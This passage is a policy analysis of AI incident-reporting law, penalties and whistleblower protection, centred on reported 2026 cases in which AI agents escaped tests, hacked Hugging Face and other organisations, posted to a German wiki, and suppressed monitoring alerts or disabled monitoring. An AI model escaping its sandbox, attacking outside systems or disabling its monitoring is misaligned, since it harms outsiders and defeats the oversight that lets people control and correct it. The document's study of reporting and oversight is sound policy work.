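A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow threshold, telling Mission Local that the legislature never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. Most security incidents at these companies have nothing to do with a model's behaviour, and a state emergency agency has no use for reports of incidents such as stolen laptops. A large number of minor reports could also hide a serious one, as happened when NHTSA received early warnings about GM's ignition switch and lost them among thousands of other documents.

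The law's narrowness also has a political defence, since a narrow law that passes can be widened later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he had worked to write a successor that was meaningful "and that he [Newsom] would sign". The Carnegie report similarly defends the whole approach, arguing that AI changes so fast that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, so a law that mainly gathers evidence is a sensible first step. But the report also calls on California to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and the present threshold keeps that evidence out.

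Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that officials would already know about incidents that cause deaths or massive damage, such as an AI system helping to kill 50 people, without a report from the developer. Officials cannot see near misses and harmless escapes for themselves, yet the law lets companies keep these private. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer owes a report of deception only after it has established that a model deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe rose materially, when the purpose of a report is to start the inquiry that would establish those facts.

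The argument about burden is weak for this law. A California report requires only four items and no analysis, and Arnold and Llerena point out that the lighter the report, the more events a law can reasonably cover. The volume would probably be manageable too. If a thousand escapes occurred in the summer of 2026, which is within the range that researchers at the companies thought possible, Cal OES would have received about 11 reports a day, few enough for a small team to read. If the law also covered every near miss, the total would rise and a severity scale would be necessary.

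A stronger objection to lowering the threshold is that it would give developers more reason not to look for failures, though the present law already gives them some.

Only part of SB 53 has a built-in process for updates, although Newsom's office told critics that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From January 2027 the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and the act gives Cal OES no power to change that definition by regulation, so lowering the threshold for a reportable incident will take another bill. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

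The threshold also makes it hard to tell whether anyone is obeying the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If no company files a report, California cannot tell whether nothing reportable has happened or companies have kept quiet. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes, and warned that silence from Google, Meta and others did not prove that their models hadn't escaped. By October, Johnson had added Google and Meta to the list of companies whose models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations.

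## How should a reporting duty be written and enforced?

The Hugging Face breach fell outside California's law, and two proposals published soon afterwards would change what such laws cover. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, argued in July 2026 that developers should report failures before they cause harm. GovAI followed in September with seven recommendations, including independent investigations and some protection for companies that come forward early. In November, Governor Newsom proposed expanding incident reporting and having the state set safety standards itself (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January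 Action* (2026).

The usual objections to wider reporting duties are that they cost too much, that secrets leak, and that officials overlook serious reports among trivial ones. The strength of these objections depends on the details of the duty.

### What should trigger a report?

Harm is the simplest trigger for a reporting duty. A company can hardly dispute a death, and officials receive few reports because few AI failures are fatal. But officials usually hear of deaths anyway, and by then it is too late to prevent them.

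A trigger based on risk catches failures earlier, but someone has to judge the risk. California has the developer decide whether a model's deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. GM had similar discretion, and took about 20 months to decide that its ignition switch was a safety defect.

Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty on what officials could learn from an event. Developers would report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach easily qualifies. The weakness is that the company decides what counts as unexpected. OpenAI did not disclose the German wiki incident because it saw the activity as another example of behaviour it had already described, so a duty to report unexpected events might not have covered it.

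A list of plain facts would avoid most of these arguments. An engineer can usually tell from the logs whether an agent

- reached a network that its test was supposed to cut off
- used a password or access key that nobody had given it
- altered its logs or switched off its monitoring
- entered, changed or posted to someone else's website or server without instructions.

None of these requires explaining why the agent acted as it did. All five of the dated 2026 incidents would have qualified, although none caused an injury.

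A fixed list will miss new kinds of failure. Arnold and Llerena want legislatures to give an agency narrow power to revise what developers must report, and they expect some events to be removed from the list once officials understand them. Companies would have to keep up with the changes, but they would find an up-to-date list easier to follow than a phrase like "materially increased".

Legislators must also decide who has to report. Matias and Zhang argue that rules for frontier developers leave out too much. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. No frontier developer would have a log of such an attack. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends combining mandatory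 reports with voluntary ones and an accessible channel for the public. Victims of a worm could use that channel, but their reports would help only if officials read them.

### Near misses and tests inside the company

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

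GovAI would make near misses reportable for much the same reason. The obvious objection is that there would be too many reports to read. If a thousand agents escaped in the summer of 2026 and near misses were ten times as common, officials would have received about 110 near-miss reports a day. NHTSA coped badly when one person had to screen 330 consumer complaints a day. NASA, which runs the reporting system that aviation set up after the TWA crash, receives about 270 reports a day and employs experienced pilots and air traffic controllers to read them. A regulator that pays for enough expert readers could probably manage. It could also let companies report near misses in quarterly batches, as US drug companies may do with side effects already on the label.

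GovAI would also require companies to report incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where most of the 2026 escapes happened. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) places frontier AI in the same class as civilian nuclear power and aviation but applies its reporting duty only after deployment. This spares companies from describing unreleased products, but the duty would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which came out of an internal test that included an unreleased model.

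Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, because developers use their best models internally first, often with fewer safeguards. They suggest regular reports on internal models instead of reports tied to each release, and would let companies combine and anonymise some of them so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. That answers much of the secrecy objection, but a combined report cannot be used to warn a particular victim. Incidents that affect an outsider therefore need individual reports, whether or not the model is secret.

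### A short notice, then a full report

A developer that discovers that an agent has escaped can report within a day what happened, which outside systems the agent reached and whether it is still running, but usually can't yet explain why it happened. Arnold and Llerena would accept a bare notice where a quick full report would hinder repairs, and the EU's Code of Practice already has companies report in stages. The first notice should contain only observed facts, because early explanations are often wrong, as OpenAI's first account of its agents' motives was.

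Most of the lessons are in the full report. Arnold and Llerena list questions that California's "short and plain statement" would leave unanswered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long detection took, and whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. Answering the last question would have revealed OpenAI's three earlier warnings. A developer should also have to correct its report when it learns more, which California leaves optional.

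Direct questions also make a reporting duty easier to enforce. NHTSA's form asked Cruise for "post-crash details", and staff could tell themselves that a vague answer was enough. If the form had asked whether the car moved after the impact, the paralegal would have had to find out or file an answer he knew was a guess. A page of yes-or-no questions also takes less work to fill in than an essay.

GovAI would then require a plan to fix the failure, with checks that the developer carries it out. Roche did not fully make the fixes it had promised UK inspectors, which shows why the checks matter.

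### Records that survive the incident

GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. For an agent, the useful records are its instructions, its actions, the model version, the safeguards in place and the alerts staff received. Storing them is cheap, since ten million agent runs at a megabyte of text each would fit on a single 10-terabyte hard drive. Privacy is a stronger objection than cost when the logs contain customers' conversations, but it hardly applies to tests with no customers.

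The developer also has to keep the records out of the agents' reach, because a log that an agent can edit is poor evidence of what the agent did. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Without a duty to keep incident records, a developer can keep none and truthfully say it has none. Companies will dislike having to create documents that plaintiffs can demand, but US drug companies must already keep their records of side effects for ten years, and nobody would accept it if one of them had none.

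GovAI also wants more reliable attribution, so that outsiders can tell whose agent they have encountered. Hugging Face could not tell at first, and the German wiki's moderator could not either. Developers could send test traffic from published network addresses, or have agents identify themselves to the sites they visit. An agent that escapes may also avoid the labelling, so this works best when the developer's network adds the label.

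### Who investigates, and who sees the result?

The outside groups that studied OpenAI's agents corrected the company's account of why the agents attacked. This is good evidence that outside investigation is worthwhile, but OpenAI had invited the groups. GovAI notes that these voluntary investigations were limited in scope and left important questions open. It wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and CSET proposes a dedicated agency.

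The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot fine anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, so companies and their staff have less to fear from it than from a prosecutor. However, its investigations often take a year or more, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. Qualified investigators are also scarce and tend to move between employers. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report with Ziosi, one has since joined Cal OES, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. According to the Governor of California, a new state law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The state could draw investigators from this registry.

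The choice of who should read the findings depends partly on the risk of leaks. Reports may contain trade secrets or describe a flaw that attackers could use, and each new recipient adds some risk. But a report that stays in one state office helps almost nobody. Arnold and Llerena would send information to whoever can act on it: federal agencies for national security, companies that run the same vulnerable software, and allied governments. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them, so American officials could learn from reports filed in Brussels.

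The public also has a claim to information about incidents. Outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, produced much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face breach from published facts. They could not have used confidential reports to a state office. A law could let a company withhold technical details while they are dangerous but require it to publish, within a few months, the date, the type of failure and the kind of outsider affected.

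### What pilots get for confessing

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system but does not run it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report an unsafe event. NASA removes the names, stores the description in a public database and sends the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing.

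If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule in the same event, the slip protects them from a fine or a suspended licence. The FAA can still record the violation. To qualify, the reporter must have

- filed within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it
- broken the rule by accident
- committed no crime and been in no accident
- shown no lack of the skill or qualifications that the licence requires
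- had no violation established in the previous five years.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

The system receives around 100,000 reports in a typical year and has collected more than two million, which is good evidence that people in aviation trust it. It is harder to show that it prevents crashes. When NASA finds a hazard, it alerts the FAA and others who can fix it. US airlines have had far fewer fatal accidents since the 1970s, but better engines, cockpit warning systems and training all contributed. The reports can't be used to measure how often an event occurs, since people choose whether to file and may be more likely to do so when they fear a penalty.

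GovAI recommends trying safe harbours for AI developers, but they would lack several features that make NASA's reporting system work for pilots. Pilots mostly fear the regulator, which can promise not to punish them, while companies mostly fear their customers and the courts. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report of 700 agents attacking a website narrows the source to a handful of developers even without a name. Pilots also have a personal stake in safety because they are on board.

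Under the FAA's separate programme for companies, an airline can avoid a fine if it discloses an accidental violation before the FAA finds it, stops it at once and fixes the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then flew them on another 1,451 flights before completing the checks, yet an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure. The next year the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million. A company should therefore get immunity only if an official who does not depend on its goodwill has checked that the dangerous activity has stopped.

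Kolt and colleagues would go further and shield developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in reporting, while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Protection from lawsuits would lower the cost of disclosure much more than a waived fine. But if the protection covered the incident itself, Hugging Face could lose its right to compensation because the company that harmed it had reported the incident. A narrower version would stop plaintiffs from using the report in court but let them prove the facts in other ways. This would remove the drafter's reason to leave things out, but the company would still fear that the report could help plaintiffs find other evidence.

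A safe harbour for AI should probably exclude deliberate breaches, incidents that outsiders have already found, and repeated failures of the same kind. Engineers are more like pilots than their employers are, so a confidential channel for individuals might copy the aviation system with fewer changes than a safe harbour for companies would.

### How large must the penalty be?

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and an earlier draft allowed up to $10 million. In the break-even rule, D is the cost of disclosure, F the fine, R the extra loss of trust and p the chance that outsiders find a hidden incident. Disclosure is cheaper than silence when

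F + R > D × (1 − p) / p

If disclosure costs $50 million and outsiders find 20% of hidden incidents, the fine and the loss of trust must together exceed 50 × 0.8 / 0.2 = $200 million to make disclosure cheaper than silence. With a $1 million fine and no loss of trust, staying silent costs the company $10.2 million on average, about a fifth of the cost of disclosure. The $10 million fine in the earlier draft would have raised that average only to $12 million.

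| Chance that outsiders find the incident | Added loss needed if disclosure costs $50 million | Added loss needed if disclosure costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 million | $10 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $40 million |
| 10% | $450 million | $90 million |
| 5% | $950 million | $190 million |

The EU's maximum fines come closer to these sums. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The largest developers have turnovers above about $6.7 billion, so they could be fined more than $200 million. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the EU's case against Roche ended after five years without a penalty.

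Legislators can also change the chance of discovery and D, the cost of reporting. If inspections raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 40%, the loss needed would fall from $200 million to $75 million. Confidential reports lower D because customers do not read them. If a confidential filing cost the company $10 million instead of $50 million, a $40 million penalty would be enough at a 20% chance of discovery. This is the best argument for confidentiality, but it holds only if the regulator makes good use of the reports.

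A company that faces a $200 million fine for one missed report will report everything, and its managers will have more reason not to look for failures. Reserving the largest fines for companies that knowingly conceal incidents reduces both problems. Daily fines would also help. At $1 million a day, the total would reach $200 million in under seven months, and a company that had already missed its deadline would still save money by reporting sooner. GM did not have this incentive because its fine was capped.

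Regulators sometimes have stronger tools than fines. Cruise lost far more when California suspended its permit than it paid in penalties. AI developers need no permit to train or test a model, so regulators have none to suspend. Newsom's recommendations would let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, but officials could not easily use that emergency power to punish a late report.

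### Lawsuits, subpoenas and false statements

Prosecutors can act against a company that lies to the government about an incident, even without an incident reporting law. Knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and Cruise admitted to a similar offence over its crash report. But silence is seldom a crime unless the company had a duty to speak. The statute covers statements to Congress only in certain settings, such as an investigation that a committee has authorised, so an evasive answer to a letter from individual members may fall outside it. A reporting duty fills much of this gap because it requires the company to make a statement that prosecutors can check.

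Officials can also demand records under consumer protection laws. The Federal Trade Commission did so in July 2023, when it asked OpenAI for documents on its chatbot's false statements about people and on a leak of users' data. After the Hugging Face breach, the states took the lead. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that a group of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows that Alabama had opened its own investigation under its deceptive trade practices law.

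California went furthest. In September 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the breach, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its precautions. The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which are not specific to AI.

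OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of the failures that OpenAI knew of. Counting the incidents that OpenAI never noticed would lower the share further. State investigators obtained the larger figure within seven weeks of the subpoena, although SB 53's reporting duty had been in force since January.

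The investigation also had limits. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says it received blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Part of the complaint also needs checking. In it, the state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's own account is that its investigators found evidence of the break-in before they contacted Hugging Face.

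OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. His statement doesn't address the figure of 80. Pusateri is right that other developers' agents have also escaped, and the lawsuit may discourage those companies from disclosing problems. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own announcement that its agents could disable monitoring, and its research report on how hard advanced models are to supervise. He would have had less evidence against a developer that had published neither.

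The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. At that rate, a $200 million penalty against one defendant would require 80,000 violations. Courts have reached totals that large by counting each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

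By early December 2026, no court had tested the allegations against OpenAI. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which is how a lawyer in Georgia exposed GM's unrecorded change to its ignition switch.

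## What can employees reveal, and what protects them?

California needed a formal investigation to learn how many times OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but at least one employee must have known about each incident the company had not made public.

An employee can tell a regulator that an incident happened, when staff first noticed it and why managers decided not to report it. Nobody else can do this if the only traces of the incident are in the developer's logs.

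Even when nobody has noticed an incident, employees can reveal that a company isn't looking for them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI in October 2026. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers noted that OpenAI's reply to Congress in August had left out the warnings.

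In the break-even model, everyone who knows about a hidden incident adds to p, the chance of exposure. Suppose 20 people know and each has a 1% chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 64%. But colleagues watch each other, and if the first person to speak loses their job, the other 19 become more cautious. More than a hundred people at Cruise heard about the dragging within hours, and none is known to have gone to a regulator on their own initiative.

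### What keeps people quiet

Whistleblowers often face retaliation at work. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined frauds in large US companies. In 82% of the cases where an employee had come forward by name, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties.

Many employees have also signed non-disclosure agreements. A court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against someone who reports a danger, but the employee may not know that. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in March 2026 that broad agreements discourage reports for this reason. The article is advocacy, since Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises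 employees of AI companies, but it describes the pressures in the industry in useful detail.

Equity is one of those pressures. Many AI laboratories pay staff largely in shares, and employees of a private company can often sell their shares only when the company organises a sale. An employee who falls out with the company may lose far more than a salary.

US law also leaves a large gap. Federal protection for private-sector workers mostly covers reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal acts. An engineer who warns of a lawful danger may have no protection. Dangers in AI are often lawful because few rules exist yet. In California's view, OpenAI did not break the state's reporting rules when it did not report the Hugging Face breach, so an employee who reported it could not have relied for protection on the company's silence being illegal.

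### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted to be able to raise concerns inside the company and in public without retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers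 flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024).

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies, including AI companies, to impede anyone from reporting to the agency. Imposing a silencing agreement breaks the rule even if the company never enforces the agreement. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

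### Warnings and dismissals since

OpenAI's critics say that little has changed. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive who had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that its safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), the campaign group Demand Progress's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her warnings and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

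On 1 October 2026 the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (summarised in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

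OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece that sides with them, gives more of their account. Korbak had been a contact for one of the groups investigating the breach. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had lost its trust by "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of a fault in OpenAI's systems, and reported it within minutes.

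The public evidence doesn't show who is right. People turn on disappearing messages to hide leaks or for ordinary privacy, and in this case the setting erased the messages that could have shown the reason. Either way, OpenAI's other staff have a reason to be more careful, including those whose job is to talk to outside investigators. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

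### Which employees does California protect?

Besides requiring developers to report incidents, SB 53 protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a danger, and may not sign a contract that prevents such a report. The contract ban matters because it applies before anyone has spoken up. OpenAI's 2024 exit terms would probably violate it if they prevented covered employees from going to the authorities.

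Few people qualify, however, because a covered employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That describes a safety researcher, but probably not a programmer who happens to see an agent's messages. Earlier drafts of the law also covered contractors. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed the group and weakened other safeguards.

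To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, a term with the same high threshold as in the reporting duty. The employee must also make the disclosure to the attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or covered colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Disclosures to journalists, outside safety organisations and the victims of an incident are not covered. Even if the three OpenAI researchers had told Redwood about a concealed catastrophe, this chapter of the law would not have protected them.

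Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must send the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. If the two OpenAI employees had used such a channel, and their warnings had met its threshold, the board could have learned of them before July.

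An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report was a contributing factor in the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. This helps when an employer offers another explanation, as in the safety executive's case. The judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and must consider how its conduct might frighten other staff. The California Legislature also let employees who win recover reasonable legal fees.

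California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, including those outside the covered group, who reports a breach of state, federal or local rules to a government agency. A developer's accountant would therefore be protected for telling the state that the developer had failed to file a required incident report, but not for reporting an escape that the developer had no duty to report.

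### New York, Europe and the federal bill

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger of a catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers |
| California, general law | All employees | A breach of state, federal or local rules | Government agencies, managers |
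| New York, general law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, supervisors |
| EU, whistleblower directive | Staff, former staff, contractors, suppliers' workers | A breach of the AI Act | The company, authorities, sometimes the public |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees, former employees, independent contractors | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress, managers |

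Unlike California's AI law, New York's general labour law protects employees who report a danger even if it is neither illegal nor catastrophic. Illinois widened its general whistleblower law in a similar way from January 2025.

In the EU, a 2019 directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned of through their work. Since 2 August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers can go straight to the authorities, and they are also protected if they go public, mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. In November 2025 the European AI Office opened an online tool that lets people report suspected breaches in any EU language and remain anonymous while answering follow-up questions.

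An engineer in San Francisco could use this tool but probably would not be protected by the directive. Member states apply the directive through their own employment laws, which rarely cover American contracts. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of violations of state, federal and local rules, but not European ones. Anonymity is therefore the better safeguard for most employees of US developers.

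In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) with cosponsors from both parties. The bill went to a committee and had not advanced by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In a September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition still named whistleblower protections as a measure that deserved Congress's attention.

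The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, a phrase that courts have interpreted for decades in cases about government employees. An employee who won a case could get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, go through it clause by clause and want it enacted, but they find several holes:

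- It protects a report of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond". A company could point to almost any response, however weak, and argue that the employee had no protection.
- It leaves unclear whether an employee can recover lost shares, which may be worth more than double pay.
- It doesn't cover people at outside testing organisations, who may see a developer misreport results but do not work for it.
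- It leaves out retaliation through an employee's visa.
- It fines nobody. The company pays only what it owes the employee.

Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. They also propose that if a company acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, courts should presume retaliation unless the company proves otherwise.

### An engineer who saw the wiki

If an OpenAI engineer had found the agents' posts on the German wiki in June 2026 and thought that someone should tell its moderator, no law in the table would clearly have protected them. Thousands of posts on a dormant site did not threaten 50 lives and probably did not pose a substantial and specific danger to the public. Keeping quiet about the posts also broke no California rule. By August, the engineer would have had a better basis for reporting to the European AI Office, since the wiki arguably fell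 under the AI Act, but their protection would have depended on which country's employment law applied.

Whistleblower laws of this kind therefore protect employees who warn of disaster better than those who report ordinary failures, though regulators learn most from ordinary failures. Legislators can deal with much of this without changing whistleblower law. If developers had to report every agent that reached a network it was supposed to be cut off from, hiding such an event would be illegal, and California's general whistleblower law would protect any employee in the state who revealed it to the state government.

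While California was preparing its law, a draft report by the state's expert group suggested protecting people who disclose lawful risks only if the company had also violated its own policies. LawAI, the institute where Arnold and Llerena work, called this condition highly unusual and advised against it in its *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025). Under such a rule, a company could reduce its employees' protection by writing weaker policies.

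### Paying for information

Protection at best puts whistleblowers back where they were before they spoke. Some US programmes also pay them. The 2015 law that raised the cap on carmakers' fines also lets NHTSA pay an employee or contractor whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

NHTSA made its first whistleblower award to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer. In 2016 he gave the agency internal documents indicating that the company should have recalled more cars for an engine fault that could cause stalls and fires. Hyundai dismissed him that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to settlements worth $210 million, including $81 million in cash. In November 2021, five years after his disclosure, Kim received more than $24 million, the maximum share of that cash. The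 agency did not finish writing the programme's rules until December 2024.

Congress modelled the scheme on the SEC's programme, which began after the financial crisis and pays the same percentages. The SEC has awarded more than $2 billion, including $279 million to one person in 2023, whereas Grassley's bill offers no rewards. The SEC also accepts tips from outsiders, and lets people stay anonymous if they act through a lawyer. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points out that employees of AI companies can already use the programme if their employer breaks securities law, for example by misleading investors about its technology.

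Simply copying these percentages into an AI law would achieve little. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in shares, sees a 50% chance of losing them by speaking out, and thinks a report has a 25% chance of leading to a penalty. The expected loss is $1 million. A 30% award covers it only if the penalty is at least

$1 million / (0.30 × 0.25) = $13.3 million

With a 10% award, the penalty would have to be $40 million. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, the largest award for one violation would be $300,000, and a programme that pays only on penalties above $1 million would pay nothing. Rewards need either large penalties or another source of funding. The EU has large penalties, but its directive provides no rewards.

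### Do rewards bring more to light?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than any other group. Auditors found 10% and the SEC 7%, although finding fraud is part of their work.

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. Healthcare companies bill the government constantly, so their employees can often use this law. The researchers found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such suits were not available.

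This is good evidence that money matters, but healthcare differs from other industries in ways besides its rewards. For example, false bills may be easier for staff to recognise than other kinds of fraud. The sample also includes only frauds that somebody exposed. The same researchers later estimated that about two in three corporate frauds go undetected, and employees may behave differently in those cases.

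Later studies mostly agree. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared US courts that treated whistleblowers more and less generously under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in settlements. In a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020), rewards made people more willing to report a wrongdoer and did not discourage those who would have reported out of conscience. By contrast, British financial regulators told Parliament in 2014 that they had found no evidence that payment would increase the number or quality of reports, but they were judging the SEC's programme when it was only three years old.

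Whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or around 70%, of the civil fraud money that the US government recovered between 1987 and 2023, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. The firm represents whistleblowers, but it drew the figures from the Justice Department's statistics. They don't show how much the government would have found by itself. Fraud against the government also has a dollar value from which to pay a reward, while an AI agent's escape usually doesn't.

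### False claims, leaks and mistrust

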